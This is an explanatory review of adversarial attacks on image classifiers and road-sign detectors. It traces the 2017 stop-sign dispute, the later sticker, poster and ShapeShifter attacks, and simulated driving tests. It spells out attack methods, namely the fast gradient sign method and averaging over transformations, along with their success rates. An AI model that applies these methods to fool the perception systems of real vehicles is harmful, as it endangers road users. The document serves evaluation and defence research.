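# Are adversarial examples a serious security threat to safety-critical AI systems? What failed and successful attacks show

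## What adversarial examples are and what would make them a security threat

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign might make a car's software misread it. Researchers fooled spam filters with altered emails in 2004, but the term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They changed photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly notice, and an image-recognition neural network then labelled them "ostrich". Since 2017, starting with work on altered stop signs, researchers have disputed whether adversarial examples endanger safety-critical systems, especially cars, or matter only in the laboratory.

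Much of the literature reserves the term "adversarial example" for inputs with changes too small to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however it looks. That definition suits a discussion of security better, because an attacker who tapes over part of a road sign does not need the tape to be invisible.

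### How an attacker finds the change

A model receives an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. It combines these numbers with its parameters, the internal settings fixed by training, to produce a score for each possible label. A cost function measures how far the scores are from the right answer. During training, the developer calculates how the cost would respond to a small change in each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the cost. An attacker can run almost the same calculation, but keeps the parameters fixed and works out how the cost would respond to a small change in each pixel. The result is the gradient, a list of numbers, one per pixel, that shows which way to change each pixel to make the model more wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane,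 tests which direction raises the probability of "cat", and nudges the picture that way.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the procedure to one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x' the altered one, J the cost function, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. The symbol ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only its direction at each pixel, +1 or −1. The step size is ε (epsilon), so no pixel changes by more than ε. The calculation takes one pass of the routine developers already use for training. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, this method made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, change its label for a photograph of a panda. Most later methods take many small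 steps and recompute the gradient after each.

A simple linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "stop sign" whenever the total is above zero. An attacker wants to lower the total but may change each input by at most 0.01. The attacker therefore lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each by 0.01. Each change takes only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 off the total, but 10,000 of them take off 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer reports a stop sign.

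If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The score then typically shifts by only 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01. Flipping the same image would take a shift sixty times that size, which random noise never produces in practice. In general, with n inputs and weights of size m, the chosen change moves the score by ε·m·n and a random one moves it by about ε·m·√n. The attacker's advantage over chance is therefore a factor of about √n, which grows with the number of inputs.

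Experiments on real models show the same contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. It misclassified 99% after they altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, using changes that were visible but too small to make the digits hard for a person to read. Szegedy and colleagues compared chosen changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified, while chosen changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none.

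It is less certain how well the linear argument explains large neural networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called it the generally accepted explanation at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument's central assumption and found that, contrary to its prediction, the networks behaved less linearly along the attacker's direction than along random ones. The worked example is best read as showing how many small changes can add up. The method works on deep networks whatever the full explanation is.

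### Why good accuracy is not evidence of resistance

Developers normally judge a model by its average error on a held-out test set, a collection of ordinary inputs that it did not meet in training. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set this measure beside the one that matters under attack. If ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and f the model, the two are

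ordinary risk = average over (x, y) of ℓ(f(x), y)

adversarial risk = average over (x, y) of the largest ℓ(f(x'), y) for any x' close to x

A sample of a few thousand images gives a fair estimate of a model's ordinary risk. Measuring its adversarial risk requires searching for the worst case around every image, which ordinary sampling doesn't do, no matter how many images are sampled. With the same parameters, the 3-versus-7 model had an ordinary error of 1.6% and an adversarial error of 99%.

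More random testing helps little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) considers a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An attacker who can search for the failing input and present it at will is much more likely to make the system fail.

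### What the attacker faces and what the attacker knows

The early experiments used classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A car needs a detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates detectors as harder to attack because the attacker has to defeat the labels in many boxes of different sizes. A hiding attack makes a system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there.

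Most laboratory attacks also edit the image file directly. A physical attack uses a real object, such as a printed sign or a sticker, and is harder because the object has to fool a camera from changing distances and angles and in any light. But *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone who alters the surroundings doesn't need to hack into the vehicle, and that one altered object can affect every car that passes.

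In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradient, while in a black-box attack the attacker has to work without that knowledge. A black-box attacker can send the model inputs and observe its answers, which according to Vassilev and colleagues typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. The attacker can also rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack designed on one model to work on another, by building a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge, and trying the result on the real target. Transfer matters a great deal for vehicles because showing a car a thousand trial signs is much slower than sending a thousand images to an online service.

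Transfer is common but not reliable. When Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial examples between six digit-recognition models, between 2% and 87% of them fooled a model they were not made for, depending on the pair. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the substitute model was too different from the target. For this reason, evaluators prefer the white-box setting and assume that the attacker knows how any defence works. They ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the specific defence or system being tested.

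A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. These assumptions can vary a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues describe a person who streams a boxing match illegally and must get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with heavy cropping, so a defence against invisible changes would be irrelevant. A success rate means very little without a threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against comparing rates across different threat models. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, stress that the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical, and that judging whether the threat is realistic takes a separate analysis of the application, the likely impact and the effort involved.

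### From a wrong label to a wrong action

A detector is one component of a car. Other software tracks objects from frame to frame, plans a path and controls the brakes. An attack succeeds at the component level if the attacked model gives the wrong output, which researchers usually count per video frame. It succeeds at the system level if the whole machine does the wrong thing, such as driving past a stop line.

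The difference matters because many component errors have no consequences. Willers and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, give the example of a car that travels at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres ahead. The usual metrics count this error the same as missing someone right in front of the bumper. Attacks can also fool a component without causing the car to do anything dangerous. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reproduced an attack that fooled its detector in about 71% of cases but caused no stop sign violations in a simulated car. Yet most research has tested only components. Of the 63 works on attacks and defences in automated driving that the survey *SoK* (2022) covers, 90.5% included component-level tests and only 25.4% included any system-level tests.

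### Security and safety

Security deals with deliberate harm rather than accidents. A detector may miss a stop sign because snow covers half of it or because a vandal has taped over the same half, and the car may behave identically in both cases. Safety work focuses on how often a dangerous situation arises by itself. ISO PAS 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that come from the limits of a function, such as incomplete perception, when nothing has broken. If a failure needs a one-in-a-billion pattern of pixels, it may be tolerable from a safety perspective. For security, the pattern's rarity is not reassuring if somebody can print it, so the risk depends on whether anyone can find the pattern and would want to.

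Evidence about security applies to safety more than the reverse. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a strong attacker cannot make a system fail anywhere within some range of conditions, chance is unlikely to do so either. But years of safe driving in ordinary weather do not show that a system can withstand an attacker. A successful attack also does not show that the system is prone to accidents, since the input that defeats it may never occur naturally.

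An adversarial example is a security threat only if several conditions are all met. A harmful input must exist, and an attacker with realistic knowledge must be able to find it and put it in front of the sensor. The error must last long enough to change what the machine does. Someone must also prefer this method to the alternatives. If there is an easier route to the same goal, Gilmer and colleagues take that as a sign that research on adversarial examples may be missing what matters for that system's security.

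### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who report that an attack failed, or who doubt that attacks matter, may be making any of four claims, which vary widely in strength.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| This attack failed on this system. | A record of the trial, with the version of the system and the conditions, and a check that the attack works on the model it was designed for. |
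| No known attack works on this system. | Trials of the full range of published attacks, each adapted to the system by people who are trying hard to break it. |
| No attack of a stated kind exists. | A mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check, that covers every input of that kind. |
| No attack will cause real harm. | System-level tests under realistic conditions, together with evidence about attackers' motives, their cheaper options and past incidents. |

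The most tempting mistake is to conclude that no attack exists because no known attack works. Uesato and colleagues asked whether the defended models of their day were free of adversarial examples or only robust to current attacks. Any particular attack finds only some of the inputs that would succeed, so testing with it can understate the adversarial risk but never overstate it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack succeeds. Failed attempts by skilled, well-informed attackers make a claim of robustness more believable but don't prove it.

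Some models have proofs of robustness, but each proof covers only a specific kind of change to the input. For example, a proof that the label will stay the same if every pixel changes by less than a certain amount does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely.

The claim about harm is a forecast about people and machines, and it can be true or false almost independently of the other claims. In Wang and colleagues' simulated car, the attack on the detector often worked, but the car still stopped. Conversely, a model may be provably robust to small pixel changes, but an attacker may still be able to defeat the car that uses it with a sticker or by removing the sign.

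## The stop sign dispute of 2017

The public argument about stop signs began with a report of an attack that did not work. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that many of them still fooled a classifier. They took the photographs from close by, and nobody had shown that a printed pattern would keep working as a car approached it. On 12 July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that the patterns they tried did not keep working. OpenAI and a group at four US universities replied to the paper, and by December the Illinois researchers had overturned part of it themselves.

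### Printed signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues tested attacks on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast detector that predicts boxes and labels in a single pass over the image. They photographed 180 stop signs from a car window and altered 100 of the photographs with three standard methods: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version that takes many small steps, and L-BFGS, the search procedure Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013. They allowed unusually large changes to give the attacks a good chance of working. They then cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because an A4 sheet is much smaller than a road sign, these distances are equivalent to viewing a real sign from a few metres away.

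| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

For each attack, Lu and colleagues divided the detection rate for altered signs by the rate for unaltered signs at the same distance. For the iterative method, this relative rate rose from 45% at 0.5 metres to 96% at 1.5 metres, and they concluded that distance disrupts the adversarial pattern.

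The raw rates weaken that conclusion. YOLO detected the altered signs about equally often at both distances (29% and 27%). The relative rate rose because YOLO became much worse at detecting ordinary signs. At 1.5 metres it missed nearly three-quarters of them, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. With 100 signs in each group, treated as independent samples, chance alone could shift the difference between two such rates by about 12 percentage points either way. The test could therefore easily have missed an attack that cut detection from 28% to 18%.

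A second measure, the "destruction rate", supports the conclusion better because it counts only signs that the detector read correctly when unaltered and misread after digital alteration. Lu and colleagues found that printing and photographing these signs undid the iterative attack in 32% of cases at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. However, the restriction left few signs to count at the longer distance.

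One attack worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues had altered another 30 signs to fool a classifier, and they also showed those prints to YOLO. For signs altered with the fast gradient sign method, YOLO's detection rate relative to unaltered signs fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres, where it detected about 2 altered signs and 9 unaltered ones. They suggested that the patterns made on the classifier were coarser, so a camera could still pick them up from a distance. The numbers are tiny, but the explanation fits attackers' finding in 2018 that smoother patterns worked at longer range.

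For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO processing two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one of them a sports ball for two frames, which the researchers attributed to ordinary error. They did not report frame counts. They argued that a car could still recognise the sign by taking a running majority vote over recent frames.

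The attack was the weakest part of the design. YOLO outputs numbers for the position of each box, the confidence that the box contains anything, and the confidence for each type of object. Lu and colleagues pushed all of these numbers towards values near zero, so much of the optimisation went into numbers that had little to do with stop signs. They acknowledged that this was "not an ideal method of attack" and said they would like to target only the stop sign confidence in future. The three methods also optimised each pattern for a single fixed view, although the experiment was about changing views.

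The paper's conclusion was more cautious than its absolute title: "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". Its discussion left open whether someone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. David Forsyth, one of the paper's four authors, told the news site Quartz that the team had examined the small question of whether straightforward existing attacks would work on self-driving cars. He said, "The correct conclusion is 'more research is needed.'"

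Other researchers interpreted the same numbers differently. Goodfellow told Quartz that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. The results at 0.5 metres support this, as the iterative attack cut detection from 65% to 29%. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University agreed and said a more sophisticated attacker would probably design the pattern to work at different angles.

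### How optimising over many views works

Within five days, OpenAI did what Papernot had described. On 17 July, Athalye's *Robust adversarial inputs* presented a picture of a cat that Inception v3, a standard image classifier, labelled a desktop computer at many sizes and rotations. Athalye first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one such cat picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. Athalye told Quartz that OpenAI had reproduced the Illinois results "in a sense" and then asked whether a determined attacker could get around them.

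A week later Athalye and Sutskever, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which they called expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack searches for pixel changes that raise the score of a wrong label in one exact image. Expectation over transformation searches for changes that raise it on average across many versions of the image:

choose x' to maximise the average over t of log P(y' | t(x')), with every pixel of x' within ε of x

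Here y' is the label the attacker wants and P the probability that the classifier gives to it, while x, x' and ε mean the same as in the fast gradient sign method. The symbol t stands for a transformation drawn at random from a set that the attacker chooses, such as zooms, rotations, shifts, changes of brightness and added noise. The attacker repeats four steps, often many times:

1. Draw a sample of random transformations and apply each one to the current image.
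2. For each transformed copy, compute the gradient and trace it back through the transformation to the pixels of the untransformed image.
3. Average these gradients and move the image a small step in the direction of the average.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

Averaging makes the result robust. Suppose one possible change raises the wrong label's score by 3 when the camera is near, but lowers it by 2 at medium range and by 2 at long range. A second change raises the score by 1 at all three distances. An attack designed only for the near view would use the first change. Averaged over the three views, the first change lowers the score by a third of a point and the second raises it by one point, so the new method uses the second.

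Athalye and Sutskever compared three ways to make a classifier label a picture of a cat as an "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1× to 5×. The ordinary attack worked only at 1×. An attack designed for five fixed zoom levels worked only at those five. Expectation over transformation, which drew zoom levels at random from the whole range, worked across that range. They also made a version that still worked under random rotations, shifts, noise and lighting changes, and they reported that printed copies fooled the classifier when viewed through a phone camera.

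OpenAI's result removed the main reason Lu and colleagues had given for reassurance, because a change of viewpoint does not by itself defeat an attacker who plans for it. But it did not address their result on YOLO, which is an object detector. OpenAI had used one cat picture and one classifier. The cat took up much of the picture, and a classifier always labels the whole picture, so the attacker only has to change which label scores highest. An attack on a detector has to suppress the label "stop sign" in every box over the sign, and the sign may appear anywhere in the scene and take up only a small part of it. Nobody had yet shown that averaging over views could overcome these difficulties.

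### Stickers that fooled a classifier

In late July, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues at the universities of Washington, Michigan, California (Berkeley) and Stony Brook moved the argument from cats to road signs with *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, which they had revised by September. They used the same basic idea of averaging over views, searching for one pattern that would work across photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They confined the pattern to the sign, because an attacker can't repaint the background, and favoured colours that a printer can reproduce.

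Evtimov and colleagues tested a poster that covered the whole sign and looked like a faded stop sign, and stickers that covered parts of it and resembled graffiti or abstract art. The attacker had white-box access to the model but could change only the sign. The main target was a small network they had trained on 17 types of US road sign, which was 91% accurate on ordinary images.

The classifier labeled the poster a "Speed Limit 45" sign in all 15 photographs, each taken from a different position between 5 and 40 feet away. It gave the same label to the sign with abstract art stickers in all 15 photographs, and to the sign with graffiti stickers in 10 of 15. The researchers then filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The classifier misread the poster in all 37 frames and the sign with the art stickers in 28 of 33. A second classifier, trained mainly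 on German signs, misread a sign with art stickers made for it in 28 of 32 frames.

These are high success rates on a real object seen from a moving car, and they showed that physical attacks on road sign recognition can survive changing views. But the researchers cropped each frame to the sign and shrank the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before passing it to the classifier. In a car, software would have to find the sign first. The paper also excluded the rest of the car's control system.

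Some press reports omitted these limits. According to SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report*, the researchers "tricked self-driving cars" in 100% of test cases. The researchers actually recorded the video with a phone on an ordinary car, not a self-driving one, and ran the classifier on it afterwards.

### The October reply

On 9 October, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues from the Illinois group tested the new signs on two detectors. They used YOLO and the slower, more accurate Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions likely to contain objects and then classifies each one. Evtimov and colleagues supplied some of the images and videos at full resolution. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues published example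 frames and videos but no counts, and wrote that the effects were too strong to need significance testing.

They gave several reasons why fooling the cropped classifier had been easier:

- Cropping tightly to the sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, which are the very things a physical attack has to survive.
- A detector's boxes are never exact, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage slightly shifted and rescaled each time.
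- A detector also uses the scene around the sign, which the crop removes.
- At 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker may need to alter fewer pixels than in the larger area that YOLO uses for each prediction.

All four explanations are plausible, but the October experiment did not distinguish between them. A simpler explanation is that the attack did not transfer to the detectors. Evtimov and colleagues had designed their patterns for two small classifiers and had never optimised them against YOLO or Faster R-CNN, and attacks often fail on models they were not designed for. Evtimov later made this point in a comment on Shepherd's blog post *Three Paper Thursday*. He wrote that his team had never claimed to fool detectors, that there was "no reason to expect" the attack to work on them, and that the two groups had cleared up the misunderstanding.

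Lu and colleagues also offered a theoretical argument. If a sign fools a network from every angle and distance, the network's errors must follow a consistent pattern as the viewpoint changes, and they saw no good reason to expect that. They thought it more likely that the cropping had hidden the problem. OpenAI's cat had already weakened this argument, since it kept its wrong label across a wide range of sizes and rotations without cropping. Lu and colleagues knew of the cat and objected that the version that worked under rotation looked obviously tampered with. That is a fair point about stealth, but it does not explain the consistent errors.

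Lu and colleagues wrote at the end of their abstract that "there is currently no evidence" that any pattern could fool a detector across all these conditions. In the discussion section, they added that detectors are not necessarily immune. They claimed only that they had failed to make such a pattern and that nobody else had published one.

### Physical signs that fooled a detector

On 7 December, 59 days after the sentence appeared, three of the same four researchers contradicted it by publishing physical signs that fooled Faster R-CNN. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry fixed the main faults of the July attack by targeting the stop sign score directly and optimising over many views. They filmed 22 approaches to real stop signs, marked the corners of the sign in selected frames, and used the corners to fit a trial pattern onto each sign at the right size and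 slant. The attack then changed the pattern in hundreds or thousands of very small steps, each lowering the average stop sign score across the training frames.

The researchers made three patterns, and all three worked well when added digitally to video that had not been used in the optimisation. They then printed each pattern, stuck it to a real 30-inch stop sign and drove past. The two milder patterns had little measurable effect. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the first in 121 of 185 frames and the sign with the second in 86 of 201, compared with 109 of 187 and 77 of 159 for ordinary signs nearby.

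The third pattern, which the researchers described as much more extreme, did work. They printed it in a darker and a brighter version and filmed each against trees and against the sky. Adding up the frames from all four conditions gives these totals for Faster R-CNN:

| Distance | Altered sign detected | Ordinary sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 frames (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
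| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

The attack was strongest at medium range and had little effect close to the sign. In July the same group had instead expected a car to recognise the sign from far away and the pattern to work only up close.

Detection rates varied widely between conditions, which the totals don't show. Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected the brighter print in only 1 of 35 frames and the ordinary sign in 29 of 35. Against the sky, it detected the darker print in 43 of 67 frames. With the brighter print against the sky, it detected the altered sign in 22 of 65 frames and the ordinary one in 20 of 61. Because it missed both signs about equally often, that condition provides little evidence about the attack.

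Lu and colleagues noted that poor contrast between the pattern and the tree behind it may have contributed to the best result, and other researchers later objected that even a person would have found the sign hard to see. But the comparison also understates the attack's effect in one respect. The ordinary signs were only 20 inches across, and smaller signs are harder to detect, so an ordinary sign the same size as the altered one would probably have scored higher.

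The paper also reported that a physical attack on a detector needed large, obvious changes. The researchers took this to suggest that the box-finding step acts as a natural defence. Attacks that confined the pattern to one region of the sign, as a sticker would, mostly failed. Even in digital tests, they only sometimes hid distant signs and did not hide signs at medium or close range.

### Stickers on detectors, and ShapeShifter

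Two weeks later the sticker researchers, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, reported the opposite in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. They said two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign could fool YOLO and often Faster R-CNN. The note included sample frames and links to videos, but no success rates and few details of the method. On 31 December Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues added in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* that both detectors recognised the stickered sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away, too late for a car to react.

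Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published the full results in 2018 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They reported that their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random at each stage of the optimisation. They also lowered the highest stop sign probability in any box, and smoothed the pattern so that it would still work at a distance. They designed the patterns for YOLO v2, then tested Faster R-CNN on the same videos, which began 30 feet from the sign. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

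| Alteration and setting | YOLO v2 (the target) | Faster R-CNN (by transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The outdoor sticker figure of 63.5% does not contradict the December finding that attacks on part of a sign mostly fail, because the two groups attacked different detectors. Lu and colleagues designed their partial patterns for Faster R-CNN, while the 63.5% figure is for YOLO v2. The same stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in only 18.9% of outdoor frames, though nobody had optimised them for it. The 2018 result therefore shows that stickers can defeat one widely used detector, but not that the earlier failure on the other was a mistake.

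The rates in the table also lack a control, since Eykholt and colleagues gave no matching counts for an unaltered sign. The July experiment had shown that YOLO could miss many ordinary signs when they looked small, so the stickers may not have caused all of the misses.

The clearest evidence came from a third group, at Georgia Tech and Intel. In April 2018, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues used expectation over transformation to attack Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*, with full knowledge of the model. In each round, they pasted the sign onto different backgrounds, distorted it at random, and attacked the labels in all the proposed regions at once. They changed only the red part of the sign so that a person could still read the white lettering.

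They then drove towards the altered sign in a car park at 5 to 15 mph, with a real stop sign beside it as a control. Faster R-CNN recognised the real sign in every frame. They tested three patterns over 1,217 frames, and the detector recognised an altered sign as a stop sign in only one frame. In most of the other frames it detected nothing there, and in the rest it usually reported a person or a sports ball. The control shows that the detector wasn't just poor at finding signs, a possibility the July results had left open.

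Chen and colleagues also reported limits to the method. They had not simulated steep viewing angles, and from 60 degrees to the side the detector recognised all three signs. Fainter versions of the patterns caused errors in only 13% to 53% of indoor photographs, compared with 73% to 93% for the bold ones. The patterns also transferred poorly to other models, and six other detectors found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of one pattern. An attacker without access to the car's own model would have had much less success with these signs.

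### Which claims held up

| Claim | When made | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| An approaching car will read most frames correctly, however visible the alteration (Lu and colleagues, July) | Went beyond the evidence, which came from three methods not designed for changing views | Wrong, as the drive-by tests of December and April showed |
| Standard attacks weaken when the view changes (Lu and colleagues, July) | Right, though the evidence was noisy | Still holds; OpenAI reproduced the effect on a classifier |
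| Changing viewpoints cannot be relied on for protection (Athalye and Sutskever, July) | Right for classifiers | Holds for detectors too |
| There is no evidence of physical patterns that fool a detector (Lu and colleagues, October) | Right | Out of date from 7 December |
| Fooling a classifier is very different from fooling a detector (Lu and colleagues, October) | Right | Still holds |
| These are the first adversarial examples to fool detectors (Lu and colleagues, December) | Wrong for digital images, which another group had used against detectors earlier in 2017 | The physical signs do appear to have been the first |
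| Attacks on a detector need large, visible changes (Lu and colleagues, December) | Right for physical signs | Fits the 2018 results |
| Attacks on part of a sign mostly fail (Lu and colleagues, December) | Right for the group's own attempts on Faster R-CNN | Wrong as a general rule, since stickers fooled YOLO v2 |

The result reversed between July and December because the attacks improved, not because the detectors got worse. The attackers improved mainly by optimising for changing views and targeting the stop sign score directly. By July, Papernot had already suggested the first change to a reporter, and Lu and colleagues had proposed the second in their own discussion section. This case does not show whether such quick reversals are typical, but the negative result here depended heavily on how hard the researchers had tried.

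Both sides also made claims about cars that their experiments could not support. In July the Illinois group wrote that a car's controller would make the right decision most of the time. In December Evtimov and colleagues wrote that a real autonomous vehicle "would not see" the stickered sign and might crash. Neither group had tested a complete driving system. A car that takes a majority vote over frames might still stop if an attack works in a third of them but run the sign if it works in two-thirds, though much depends on which frames are affected and how far away the car is at the time. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that the effect on a full control system was an open question. Other researchers later studied it in simulated driving systems and on cars already on sale.

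## Stop sign attacks tested on a complete driving system

A group based mainly at the University of California, Irvine, connected detectors like those attacked in 2017 and 2018 to a simulated car that could brake. The group's main study, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, includes a negative result and an attack that reversed it.

### From detection to braking

Wang and colleagues assembled a driving system from widely used parts. It runs a detector, then a tracker that keeps the sign on record when the detector briefly misses it, then a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and finally a controller for the brakes.

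The tracker starts a track only after several detections in a row, so that one false detection doesn't stop the car. It deletes the track only after several misses in a row. Apollo requires 4 detections to start a track and 6 misses to delete it. Autoware, an open-source driving system, requires 3 detections and 5 misses. One research tracker deletes a track only after 40 misses, or two seconds of video at 20 frames per second.

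The remaining quantity is the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. With hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. To make the car cross the stop line, an attacker must ensure that the tracker has no record of the sign when the car reaches that distance. If the detector finds the sign later, the car can brake but will overshoot the line. If the tracker already has a record of the sign, the attack must last long enough for the tracker to delete it.

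### Measured signs and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues chose the most effective published attacks on four detectors. They used the 2018 stickers of Eykholt and colleagues for YOLO v2, and attacks from 2019 and 2022 for the others. They could not obtain code for any of the three attacks, so they rebuilt two and printed sign images that the third team had shared. Their copy of the stickers fooled YOLO v2 in 61.0% of outdoor frames, close to the original 63.5%.

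The researchers placed each full-size sign at the roadside and filmed it with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this distance into nine ranges, recorded at least 400 frames in each, and calculated how often the detector found the sign in each range. They then ran the driving system on a sunny San Francisco street in the SVL driving simulator. The simulator supplied a correct detection of the sign in every frame, and the researchers deleted detections at random to match the measured rates. For example, if the detector had missed the sign in 60% of the real frames from some range, they deleted each simulated detection in that range with 60% probability. They made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs.

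The simulated car never crossed the stop line. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine ranges. Wang and colleagues reported the averages for altered signs, and those for ordinary signs are calculated from their published detection rates.

| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
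| 2018 stickers, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| 2019 attack, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| 2019 attack, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The stickers' 71% success rate is much less impressive given that YOLO v2's miss rate for an ordinary sign was 66%. YOLO v2 never detected an ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away, so in five of the nine distance ranges almost any sign would count as a successful attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack on YOLO v5 raised the miss rate from 26% to 41%, which makes it a fairer test of whether an attack that works on the detector also works on the whole driving system. In that test, the car still stopped every time.

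### Why the car still stopped

The attacks worked best at long range, and the detectors recovered before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the braking distance is about 15 metres. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the 2019 sign in 90.4% of frames and missed it in 9.6%. The car covers those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, which is about seven frames at 20 frames per second, the camera rate used in the paper's own calculations. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven would be

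0.096⁷ ≈ 0.000000075

or about 1 in 13 million.

That figure overstates how safe the car is, because with Apollo's settings the attacker only has to prevent four detections in a row, not cause seven misses. Seven independent frames with a 90.4% detection rate contain four consecutive detections about 86% of the time. Including the detections from 20 to 25 metres, where the rate was 38.2%, raises this to about 90%. On these assumptions, the sign would still be untracked at the braking distance in roughly one approach in ten. If the true violation rate were one in ten, ten test runs would have about a 35% chance of showing no violations, so the zeros in the table show that violations were uncommon but don't rule them out.

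Neighbouring frames in real driving share the same light, background and viewing angle, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next. Suppose an attack fooled the detector in every frame of 9.6% of approaches and in no frame of the others. The average miss rate would still be 9.6%, but the chance of seven straight misses would be about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 13 million if misses were independent. The simulation dropped each detection independently, so it could not reproduce this clustering and may have understated the danger of weak attacks. It could also have overstated the danger of strong attacks, since a few detections that come together can start a track.

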